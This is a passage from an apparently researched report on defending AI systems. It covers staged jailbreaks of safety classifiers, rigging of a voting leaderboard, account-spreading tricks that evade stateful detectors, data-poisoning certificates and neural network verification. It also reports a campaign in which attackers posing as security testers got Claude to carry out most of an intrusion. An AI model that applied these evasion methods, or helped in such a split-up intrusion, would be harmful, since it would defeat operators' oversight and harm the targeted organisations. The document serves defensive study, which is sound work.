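The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so they overstate what a typical attempt achieved. The costs also leave out months of research. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* says a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. The attack defeats only the classifier, so the researchers added a jailbreak that people had already found to get past the refusals trained into the models.

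Davies and colleagues say the search also triggers many flags, the alerts a classifier raises when it blocks a query. Even if the classifier had blocked only one query in ten, the search against Claude would have produced 66,000 flags. The companies had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans, and the researchers expect that an ordinary account would have lost access. They therefore recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns across many queries as well as judging each one separately.

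UK AISI reports that both companies have developed defences against this specific attack, but does not describe them. Anthropic has shared early findings that training a classifier on strings the attack produced may help it detect new ones. Switching at random between two similar classifiers may also help, even if each is vulnerable alone, presumably because the attacker can no longer tell whether a changed result comes from a better string or a different classifier. Anthropic also found that probes may be harder to fool with this attack than classifiers that read text.

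The version that the institute attacked dates from a few days before 1 December 2025, when Anthropic began running its final system, the one with the probe, alongside live traffic. The attack therefore probably broke an earlier design, and its success does not show that the final system is equally weak. The evidence that the final system would resist the attack is preliminary and comes from Anthropic.

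### Whether stacked filters multiply protection

If one filter misses 10 per cent of attacks and a second misses 10 per cent of what remains, together they miss only 1 per cent. Results on recorded attacks seem to support this. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their testers' prompts, 14 per cent succeeded against a model protected only by its safety training. An input classifier reduced this to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

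McKenzie and colleagues tested attacks designed around layered safeguards. They built a pipeline with input and output classifiers that reduced the success rate of existing attacks to zero on a set of requests for help with causing catastrophic harm. They then attacked the pipeline in stages, without seeing inside it, and succeeded 71 per cent of the time. When they had no access to the target and had to prepare the attack elsewhere, they succeeded 33 per cent of the time.

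An attacker who can defeat a pipeline's layers one at a time needs far fewer attempts than one who has to beat them all at once. Suppose a pipeline has three layers, and each independently lets through one random attempt in 100. Beating all three at once takes a million attempts on average. Finding something that defeats each layer separately and then combining the parts takes about 300, because the attempts needed for each layer add instead of multiplying. In practice, the parts may interfere with each other, which would make the attack harder than this. The AISI team's attack on Claude and GPT-5 combined two parts, one for the model's refusals and one for the classifier.

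An operator can make staged attacks harder by returning the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request. It can also choose layers that fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more recorded attacks than combining the two text classifiers. They tuned each combination's weights on the same attacks they used to test it, which inflates the results somewhat, but equal weights did almost as well.

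This is a good reason to prefer varied layers, but testing on recorded attacks cannot show how well the combination would withstand an attacker who adapts to it. Nasr and colleagues report that their adaptive attacks still worked against several guardrails used together. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attackers.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

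Researchers met the same problem earlier with adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. An attacker might change a few pixels in a scanned invoice so that software reads a 1 as a 7. Correcting such errors proved difficult, so many researchers tried to detect altered images instead, which seemed easier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed all ten of the detectors they examined. Many failed even against attackers who did not know which detector they faced.

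Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly. Suppose a system accepts every clean image and labels it correctly, and that when an attacker alters an image by a distance of up to ε, it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Anyone could turn this system into a classifier that always gives the correct label, without alarms, for alterations up to ε/2.

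The new classifier takes an altered image, searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the original system accepts, and outputs that image's label. The search always succeeds, because the clean original lies within ε/2 and the system accepts it. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean original, so by assumption its label is correct.

Anyone who claims to have a robust detector is therefore also making a claim about a robust classifier, which researchers had found very hard to build. Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known, which suggests that their developers had tested them against weak attacks.

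The theorem does not rule out good detectors, because the classifier it constructs is far too slow to use. If an image has 100 pixels and each pixel's value can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the classifier has to examine 3¹⁰⁰ images, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A fast detector could therefore exist even if no fast classifier does. Tramèr offers the result as a sanity check on surprising claims.

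The theorem also requires a clean original with a known label and a measure of distance. A jailbreak is rarely a slight alteration of a clean text, and two sentences that differ by one word can have opposite meanings, so the proof does not apply to safety classifiers. The case against relying on these classifiers rests on the attacks that have succeeded.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Attacks on a chatbot may be much rarer than the hostile invoices in the earlier example, and then even a more precise detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose that a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises false alarms on only 0.1 per cent of honest conversations, and that ten of a million conversations are attacks. The detector catches about ten of them and raises

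999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms are real. Catching the remaining attacks would hardly change this. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a hundredth of the assumed rate.

Few published detectors come close to that. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that tracks how the model's internal representation of a prompt changes from layer to layer. It still caught 85 per cent of jailbreaks designed to evade it, while rival detectors that use a model's internals caught almost none. This is one of the better results against adaptive attacks, though the detector's own developers ran the test, on small models that are several years old. At the setting where it caught 95 per cent of ordinary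 jailbreaks, it also flagged 5 per cent of honest prompts, which would mean 50,000 false alarms in a million conversations. Anthropic's final system refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, or 500 in a million.

How much false alarms matter depends on what the operator does with them. If the system only withholds an answer, it annoys 1,000 honest users in a million. If staff spend five minutes on each alarm, they need about 84 hours to find ten attacks. If the operator closes an account after a single alarm, about 99% of the people who lose their accounts are innocent.

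Repeated alarms are much better evidence of an attack than a single alarm. At Anthropic's false-alarm rate, an honest user who sends 1,000 queries would set off half an alarm on average. If false alarms were independent, the chance of that user setting off ten or more would be about two in ten billion, whereas an automated search like the institute's would pass ten almost immediately. But some honest users set off more false alarms than others. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers' false refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A working chemist could therefore set off ten alarms without doing anything wrong. An attacker could also stay below ten alarms per account by spreading the queries over many accounts.

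## Campaigns spread across many accounts

Spreading an attack over many accounts also works against systems that collect opinions from the public. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models chosen at random, and votes for the better one before the site reveals their names. False votes could change which model a company chooses, even though they wouldn't change how any model behaves. Arena also publishes some of the votes, so a developer who trained a model on them would also be training on any false votes among them.

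A public ranking is open to Sybil attacks, in which one actor operates many accounts, because it doesn't limit participation to named people the way a company can limit who approves a prompt change.

### Recognising the unnamed models

To promote a model on a voting-based leaderboard, an attacker first has to recognise its answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) tried this with 22 models in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90 per cent of the time, but the site already discarded votes when an answer named its model.

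The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier for each prompt, using 50 answers from the target model and 50 from others. The classifier used only which words an answer contained and how often. On ordinary English prompts, it was right 92 to 96 per cent of the time for the seven models they list. Prompts about mathematics or in other languages worked better, and the best ones exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Collecting answers to 200 prompts cost at most $440.

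### How many votes move a model

Arena turns votes into scores with a standard statistical model, named Bradley–Terry after its inventors. It assumes that the chance of model A beating model B depends only on the gap between their scores, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64 per cent of the time. The site chooses the scores that best fit all the votes.

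Huang and colleagues added false votes to an offline copy of the ranking, built from about 1.7 million past votes. They assumed that the attacker could recognise the target with 95 per cent accuracy and would vote only in battles that seemed to include it. The table shows how many votes some changes to the ranking took, and how many prompts the attacker had to submit to cast them.

| Change in rank | False votes | Prompts submitted |
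|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues write that moving a model by one place takes fewer than 1,000 votes. That was true of six of the eight one-place moves they tried among the top five. The exceptions were the fall from third to fourth and a rise from fourth to third, which took 1,236 votes. The third-placed model already had about 77,500 votes, far more than most of its neighbours, so each false vote had less effect on its score.

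Most of the attacker's prompts were wasted because the target was rarely in the battle. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other battles. Suppose the attacker's model is ranked just behind a rival. When the rival meets a third model, a vote for the third model lowers the rival's score. A vote against a model that the rival has often beaten also lowers it, because those wins now count for less. The attacker trains a classifier to recognise every model, then casts whichever vote most helps its own model's ranking.

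In a simulation where the attacker knew all the models' names, 20,000 false votes raised the target model by about ten places on average. An attacker who concentrated on battles with the target gained about four places. Min and colleagues say hundreds of votes are enough to improve a model's rank. In their results, 5,000 votes raised the target by about five places on average, so hundreds may be enough for a rise of one or two places but not for a large one.

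The two studies also count votes differently. Min and colleagues count every battle as a vote, so by their measure the rise from fifth to first in the table took 206,000 votes. Their method is therefore much more efficient than it appears from the headline figures. It was less effective when the attacker had to guess the names. In a smaller simulation with 25 models, the target rose an average of five places when the attacker had the full voting records and three when he had only the public scores.

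Neither team cast false votes on the live site, but Min and colleagues tested their classifier on real answers from it. They used three models and several sets of 30 prompts, and the classifier recognised between 22 and 30 answers in each set. Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

### Testing whether a voter is honest

Huang and colleagues propose comparing each user's votes with those of ordinary users. The site first calculates L, the probability that an honest user would have voted in exactly this way, and then

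T = −2 ln L,

which is larger for less likely votes. It simulates many honest users who cast the same number of votes and finds the share whose T is at least as large. If this share, called the p-value, is below 1 per cent, the site treats the user as suspicious.

Suppose honest users prefer model A to model B 80 per cent of the time, and an attacker always votes for B. The probability that an honest user's three votes would all go to B is 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. No other set of three votes is as unlikely, so the p-value is also 0.8 per cent and the test flags the account.

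The attacker can avoid this by adding ordinary votes. If he casts seven more votes for A, the account has three votes for B out of ten. About 32 per cent of honest users would cast at least that many for B, so the account now passes the test. He can also spread the false votes across accounts, casting only two from each. Two votes for B have a p-value of 4 per cent, so the test flags none of the accounts, however many he uses.

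Min and colleagues found that attackers can often evade detection by mixing in ordinary votes. When about 20 per cent of an attacker's votes were ordinary, the test detected the attack only 20 per cent of the time, and the target lost less than 15 per cent of its gain in rank. The version of the attack that uses only public scores was hard to detect even without ordinary votes.

The test has few votes per user to analyse. The 1.7 million votes came from about 477,000 users, an average of about 3.5 each, so an attacker who casts three or four votes per account looks typical. A 1 per cent cut-off could also flag up to about 4,800 honest users.

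A more careful attacker can consult the public ranking and vote as an average user would in every battle that doesn't involve the target. Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly false scores. An attacker who copies them can be detected because his votes fit the published scores better than they fit real users' preferences. Adding more noise to the scores catches more attackers but makes the ranking less accurate, a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to rank models. This method also wouldn't catch an attacker who paid people to judge the other battles honestly. Huang and colleagues accept that they cannot stop an attacker with enough money, and aim to make attacks more expensive.

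Min and colleagues tested a defence that ignores which account cast each vote, so spreading votes across accounts doesn't help the attacker. It uses past results to estimate each model's chance of winning and discards votes against strong favourites. With the cutoff set at 70 per cent, the attack still gained six or seven places, compared with about ten without the filter. The filter also discards honest votes for the weaker model, so it would tend to preserve mistakes already in the ranking.

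### What protects the ranking now

Before Huang and colleagues began working with Chatbot Arena, the site had protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote, and some detection of malicious users. When they published in January 2025, the site was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from bots.

Huang and colleagues describe the attacker's bill with a formula. If an attack needs N actions and the site allows m per account, the cost is

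⌈N/m⌉ × (cost of an account) + N × (cost of an action) + (cost of the classifier),

where ⌈N/m⌉ means N/m rounded up. Take the rise from fifth to first, with 206,000 prompts, and suppose that the site allows 100 per account and that an account costs a dollar. The attacker needs 2,060 accounts and pays $2,500 in all, including the $440 for the classifier. That is cheap advertising for an AI company.

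Refusing repeated prompts might be more effective. Huang and colleagues estimate that training a classifier for each new prompt would cost about $2.20, or roughly $453,000 for the same attack. But Min and colleagues' classifier still worked on prompts it had not seen in training, so their attacker could avoid most of this expense.

It is hard to tell which protections Arena still uses. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated on 30 April 2026, explains how the site chooses and ranks models but does not mention any measures against false votes. Arena's *FAQ* says the site counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, and invites users to vote as often as they like. This does not show that Arena has dropped its earlier defences, since a site has good reason not to describe its detection methods to attackers. Arena publishes its ranking software and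 a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the ranking calculations but not whether the voters were real.

Growth has not necessarily made the ranking harder to manipulate. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than three million votes and 400 public models. That is fewer votes per model than in the simulations, which used 1.7 million votes on 129 models. Arena can also list a model after as few as 1,000 votes. It may show new and leading models more often, so an attacker promoting one of them would waste fewer prompts.

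### An intrusion divided into ordinary tasks

Evidence about real campaigns against AI models comes mostly from the companies that run the models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to break into other organisations' computers, dividing the work into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

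According to a summary of Anthropic's report by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attackers convinced Claude that they were a cybersecurity firm testing defences. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation independently. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations worldwide, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

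A real security tester might ask for help with each of the same tasks. The tester has the owner's permission, but a classifier that reads one request at a time cannot verify this. Reading the whole conversation might not be enough either, because an authorised test and an intrusion can follow the same steps. An AI company could ask for outside evidence, such as confirmation from the organisation that owns the computers, just as a payment needs support from a source the thief does not control. This would slow down honest testers, who often work under confidentiality agreements.

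According to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations, shared its findings with government agencies and added new classifiers. Both this article and the law firm's summary rely on Anthropic's report, so neither independently confirms it. The targets could confirm the break-ins, but they would not have the conversations that show how much of the work Claude did.

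### The accounts used to copy Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed much larger campaigns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Their alleged aim was distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models.

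The companies are accused of copying Claude's abilities, which is extraction rather than manipulation of its behavior. But someone who can open 24,000 accounts to copy a model could also use them to search for a jailbreak, and the operator would have the same difficulty linking the accounts.

Each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which a busy customer could easily reach. The accounts were suspicious mainly as a group. TechInformed reports that Anthropic claims all the campaigns used a consistent technical design built on clusters of fraudulent accounts. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* adds that the operations used commercial proxy services, which hide a customer's network address by relaying traffic so that it appears to come from somewhere else. But a large cluster of accounts that all reach Claude in the same way still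 forms a pattern.

AI Productivity attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. A detector that looked only for enormous volume might have found MiniMax's campaign and missed DeepSeek's.

Outsiders can verify very little of this because Anthropic holds the traffic records. Without access to them, nobody can check how reliably Anthropic linked the accounts to each other or to the three companies. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, though neither fact is a reason to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2026) reports the charge as Anthropic's allegation, and TechInformed notes that none of the three companies had responded when it published.

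### Detectors that remember earlier queries

An operator can look for an attack across a series of queries instead of judging each one alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed this for classifiers that people use over the internet. An attacker who cannot see inside such a classifier has to send it many slightly different versions of an input and learn from the answers. The detector stores past queries, finds the k most similar to each new one, and raises a flag if they are unusually close.

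Chen and colleagues also described a way to evade their own detector, called "query blinding". The attacker disguises each query so that it no longer resembles the others, but still learns what he needs from the answer.

Dividing the queries among accounts is simpler. *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains that the detector can raise at most one flag for every k + 1 queries. With k set to 50, an attack with 51,000 similar queries causes at most 1,000 flags. If the detector compares each query only with others from the same account, an attacker with 1,020 accounts can send 50 queries from each and cause no flags.

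*Blacklight* (2020) makes a related criticism of the 2019 detector. Because that detector resets after each detection to save computation, it catches only a small proportion of an attack's queries, and an attacker with several accounts can continue. Blacklight computes a set of partial hashes for each query, so similar images can have some hashes in common. Comparing hashes is fast, which makes it more practical to search a history that covers every account.

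*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that later attacks got past Blacklight too, and that honest users can also send queries that resemble one another. For example, a customer who uploads stills from a security camera may look like an attacker making small changes to one image. *AdvQDet* (2024) had already argued that all existing detectors of this type made a poor trade-off. A definition of similarity loose enough to catch disguised queries also flags honest users like this customer.

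Another method, boundary detection, ignores similarity and counts queries for which the classifier's two most likely answers are almost equally probable. An attacker searching for a weakness tends to send many of these. Counting such queries might also help to detect the UK AI Security Institute's automated jailbreak search, which works with inputs near the classifier's cut-off, although that search targets a different kind of classifier. However, boundary detection counts queries separately for each account, so an attacker can again spread them across many accounts.

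These methods would do little against the espionage group. They detect repeated variations on one query, or queries that produce uncertain classifier results, but the steps of an intrusion differ from one another and each may look clearly harmless. To catch a task divided into such steps, the operator would need a detector that analyzes a customer's requests together to identify their combined purpose. If the attacker also gave each step to a different account, the operator would have to link the accounts before the detector could do this.

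### How many accounts an attack needs

Suppose an attack causes Q flags in total and the operator bans an account after b flags. Each account can contribute at most b flags before it is lost, so the attacker needs about

Q / b

accounts, unless the operator can link them. The table shows how many accounts the institute's search against Claude would need at different limits, using the earlier estimate of 66,000 flags, or one query in ten. The last column gives the share of honest users who would lose their accounts if each sent 1,000 queries and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of them, independently of each other.

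| Flags before a ban | Accounts the attacker needs | Honest users banned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66,000 | 39% |
| 3 | 22,000 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 13,200 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 6,600 | about 2 in 10 billion |

A stricter limit raises the cost of the attack proportionally, but the number of innocent people banned rises much faster. A limit of three flags would already be hard to justify to honest customers, and an attacker with 24,000 accounts, the number used in the copying campaigns, could still finish the search.

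Linking the accounts lets the operator stop the attack much sooner. If the attacker's 22,000 accounts use only 40 payment cards and the operator applies the limit of three flags to each card, the attack ends after 120 flags. The attacker then needs 22,000 separate cards, which are much harder to obtain than 22,000 email addresses.

Even if the operator cannot link the accounts, the attack may be visible in the total number of flags. A service that handles 10 million queries a day would expect about 5,000 false alarms. A search completed in one day would add 66,000 flags, so the operator would know an attack was under way but not which accounts were responsible. An attacker who spread the search over 100 days would add only 660 flags a day, which might pass for normal variation.

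### Identity checks and mistaken links

The most direct defence against Sybil attacks is to raise the price of an account. Huang and colleagues consider logins tied to an email address, a social media profile or a phone number the most effective way to do this. An honest user usually has one of these already and pays nothing extra, while an attacker has to acquire thousands. The price depends on what the site accepts, since email addresses cost almost nothing and an attacker can buy phone numbers or accounts that somebody else has verified.

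Official identity documents would be harder to obtain in bulk, but requiring them would exclude people who have none and leave the company holding sensitive records that could be stolen. Huang and colleagues warn that even ordinary logins could change how people use Chatbot Arena once they are no longer anonymous. The effect could be stronger for a chatbot that people ask medical or legal questions. A detector that relies on past queries adds to the problem because the company has to keep some record of what each person asked.

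Linking accounts through signals such as shared cards, network addresses and timing requires less from honest users, but it can wrongly group separate users together. Suppose that 1,000 employees of one company reach a chatbot through the same network address and each sends 1,000 queries. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, their queries would trigger about 500 false flags. An operator that treated the address as one customer and banned it after ten flags would cut off the whole company.

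The operator could avoid this by measuring the share of a group's queries that are flagged instead of the number. The company's share would be 0.05 per cent and the jailbreak search's 10 per cent, so a limit of 1 per cent would separate them. As with the false votes, the attacker could respond by adding ordinary activity, but reducing the share to 1 per cent would take nine harmless queries for every real one and make the search about ten times as expensive.

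An operator's response to a suspected link between accounts should depend on how certain the link is. If the accounts share a payment card, an address and a schedule, the operator can reasonably ban them all. If they share only an address, it could ask each user to confirm a phone number or limit how fast they can send queries. Confirming a number would take an honest employee a few minutes, but somebody running 6,600 accounts would have to do it for each one.

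## Mathematical proofs about neural networks and the machines that run them

Detectors and account limits depend on guesses about how attackers will behave, which a mathematical proof can avoid. If a network is proved to give a safe answer for every input in some range, attackers can't find an unsafe one in that range, however many people or accounts they use. Researchers have proved such properties for small networks, and an aircraft collision-avoidance system became the standard example.

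### How a verifier checked a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft is nearby. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks that could replace the table in less than 3 megabytes. Developers had tested earlier collision-avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations can't cover every combination of inputs a network accepts, so they can miss one that produces bad advice. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that could check whole ranges of inputs at once.

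Each network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and five outputs, which score "clear of conflict" and four kinds of turn. Between them are 300 units in six layers. A unit adds up weighted numbers from the previous layer to get a total z, then outputs

max(0, z).

Katz and colleagues checked, among other properties, whether the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance and speed. They used Reluplex to prove one version of this property for all 42 networks they tested, which took about three and a half hours in total.

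A verifier can split each unit into two cases, one where z is positive and the unit passes it on, and one where z isn't positive and the unit outputs 0. Once the verifier has fixed a case for every unit, the network is a set of linear equations, and a standard method can check whether any input breaks the property. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so the verifier also calculates bounds that rule most of them out.

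Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1 and computes

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x),

and the verifier has to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2, which isn't good enough. The bound is loose because it allows both units to reach 1 together. The verifier therefore splits the first unit. If x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second must output 0, so y is at most 1. Otherwise the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, which is also at most 1. The property holds in both cases, and splitting one unit was enough to settle the other. Katz and colleagues often saw the same effect in the aircraft networks, where splitting about 10 per cent of the units settled all the rest.

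Reluplex ran out of time on some checks. For one network, it found an input on which the advice disagreed with the original table, so the developers planned to retrain that network. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Many verifiers therefore return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that this is the usual tradeoff for handling large networks.

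### What verifiers can handle in 2026

An annual competition compares verifiers on the same problems and equally expensive hardware. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The table shows some of the 24 sets.

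| Network | Weights | Property to prove | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class for every point in a box around a sentence's rewordings | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Acceptable advice within stated ranges | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same class if every pixel value changes by up to 1/255 | 100 seconds |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class after small changes to between one pixel and the whole image | 20 minutes on average |

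The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found an input that violated the property in the other 1,182. It also relies on bounding and splitting, but runs on graphics processors and uses much tighter bounds than simple ranges.

The size of the largest network is a poor guide to progress. VGG16 entered the competition in 2022, and no larger network has joined it since. Some of the VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, which makes them far easier than problems where the whole image can change. The best verifier, α,β-CROWN, can still fail on much smaller networks. One competitor trained six image classifiers to be provably robust and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 checks, but it failed to finish about 5 per cent of them. One classifier labelled 57 per cent of unaltered images correctly,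 but the verifier could prove that it would stay correct for only 35 per cent of images when every pixel value could change by up to 8/255.

Verifiers also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect result for the winner and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, although these counts include answers that lacked a required counterexample. They recorded none for the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with help from Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The organisers eventually want each program to produce a proof that separate software can check, so that companies relying on the proof don't have to trust the verifier.

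Current methods are still far from being able to verify language models. A model with 7 billion weights is about 50 times as large as VGG16, and its transformer design is harder to analyse. The transformers in the competition have only two or three layers because their designers had to shrink them to make verification feasible. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents certificates for GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, but these cover individual attention calculations in its first layers, not the text it writes.

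Testing every possible input is impractical. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only submit texts and read the answers may have to try every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing avoids the size problem by using only the network's outputs. For example, to read a digit on a scanned invoice, a company's software makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, has the network classify them all and accepts the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with spread σ, called the noise level.

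If the winning answer has probability p and the runner-up has probability 1 − p, the winner stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so a noise level of 0.5 gives a radius R of about 0.64. This is a robustness certificate, a proof that the output stays the same for every attack within a stated limit.

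The formula is derived for the worst possible network, in which a flat boundary separates the two answers. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and does the most damage when the attacker pushes the cloud straight towards that boundary. If 90 per cent of the cloud lies on the correct side, its centre is 0.64 from the boundary. As long as the attacker moves the centre by less than that, more than half of the cloud stays on the correct side and the answer doesn't change.

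The company has to estimate p from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the company can be 99.9 per cent confident only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. If 100,000 copies all got the same answer, the radius would still be only about 1.9. Raising the noise level increases the radius more, but it also degrades the images, so the network makes more mistakes.

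To measure the distance between two images, the company squares the change in each pixel, adds up the squares and takes the square root. If black is 0 and white is 1, a radius of 0.64 lets the attacker change one pixel by up to 0.64, or all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by about 0.023 each, which is about six of the usual 255 steps of brightness. The certificate covers every change within that radius, including ones that nobody has tried. But turning a single pixel from white to black changes the image by a distance of 1, so even a small ink mark can fall outside the radius.

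### Why distance fits text poorly

These certificates and Tramèr's theorem about detectors both need a measure of distance, so they do not carry over to text. Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly darker, and a thief can rewrite a whole letter and still ask for the same payment. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, gives this as one reason why methods developed for images are difficult to transfer to language models. Another is that language models write their answers one token at a time.

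In the competition's sentence-classification problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a small, separate classifier then labels. The researchers generate rewordings of the sentence, convert those too, and find the smallest box that contains all the results. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. In one set of problems, the classifier must recognise when somebody is asking whether they are talking to a machine.

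The proof covers every point in the box, including many that no sentence would produce. It does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box, which an attacker has every reason to look for, or the language model that produces the numbers. The researchers suggest using such classifiers to screen inputs for larger systems, but the screen would be certified only against rewordings similar to the ones they generated.

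### A proof against coordinated poisoning

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies a related idea to training data. The developer uses a hash of each example to assign it to one of k portions, trains one classifier on each portion and takes a majority vote. Because the hash depends only on the example, adding a poisoned example doesn't move any others between portions, so the poisoned example can change at most one classifier's vote.

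Suppose that 35 classifiers vote for the correct answer, 10 for the runner-up and five for something else. The most damage a poisoned example can do is to move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After 12 poisoned examples, the correct answer still wins by 23 to 22. With 13, it could lose. In general, an answer with a votes is safe from m poisoned examples if the runner-up has b votes and

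m < (a − b) / 2.

This guarantee holds even if the attackers coordinate perfectly. They may know the hash function, choose examples that land in 12 different portions and design each one to do as much harm as possible. The guarantee is the same for one attacker as for 12. If they put a thousand examples in the same portion, they still change only one vote. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors if the attacker needs poisoned training data to make the trigger work.

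This method reduces accuracy because each classifier learns from only a small part of the data. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the answers against more than 500 added images. The winning answer needs a lead of more than 1,000 votes to withstand that many, so the 60,000 training images have to be divided among more than 1,000 classifiers, leaving fewer than 60 for each. Digits are simple enough to learn from so few examples. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that are harder to classify, the same guarantee held against only nine images added to the 50,000 in the training set.

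Later methods have improved on these results. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes using each example in several classifiers, so that each classifier is trained on more data while the developer can still limit the damage. A dramatic improvement may not be possible, however. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoned data any method can withstand. If the conjecture is right, partitioning already comes within a constant factor of that limit when the developer uses the learning method that needs the least data.

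For a language model, this defense would require an enormous amount of computation. The experiment described earlier installed a backdoor with 250 poisoned documents. To withstand that many, the winning answer would need a lead of more than 500 votes, so the developer would have to train at least 501 models on separate text and run all of them for every question. The models would also need a fixed list of answers to vote on, which a chatbot doesn't have.

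The method is more practical for a small classifier trained on examples from known contractors. The developer could assign all of a contractor's examples to the same portion, so that the proof's limit would apply to the number of colluding contractors instead of the number of examples. With votes of 35 to 10, any 12 contractors could collude without changing the answer, however many examples each supplied. Like the cap on each contractor's examples, this protection can fail if one person registers as 13 contractors.

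### When the machine does not match the proof

Most verifiers analyse a network as if its calculations were exact. Real processors round numbers, and the results can differ between machines, as with the compressed copies. A proof about the exact network may therefore not hold for the one that runs.

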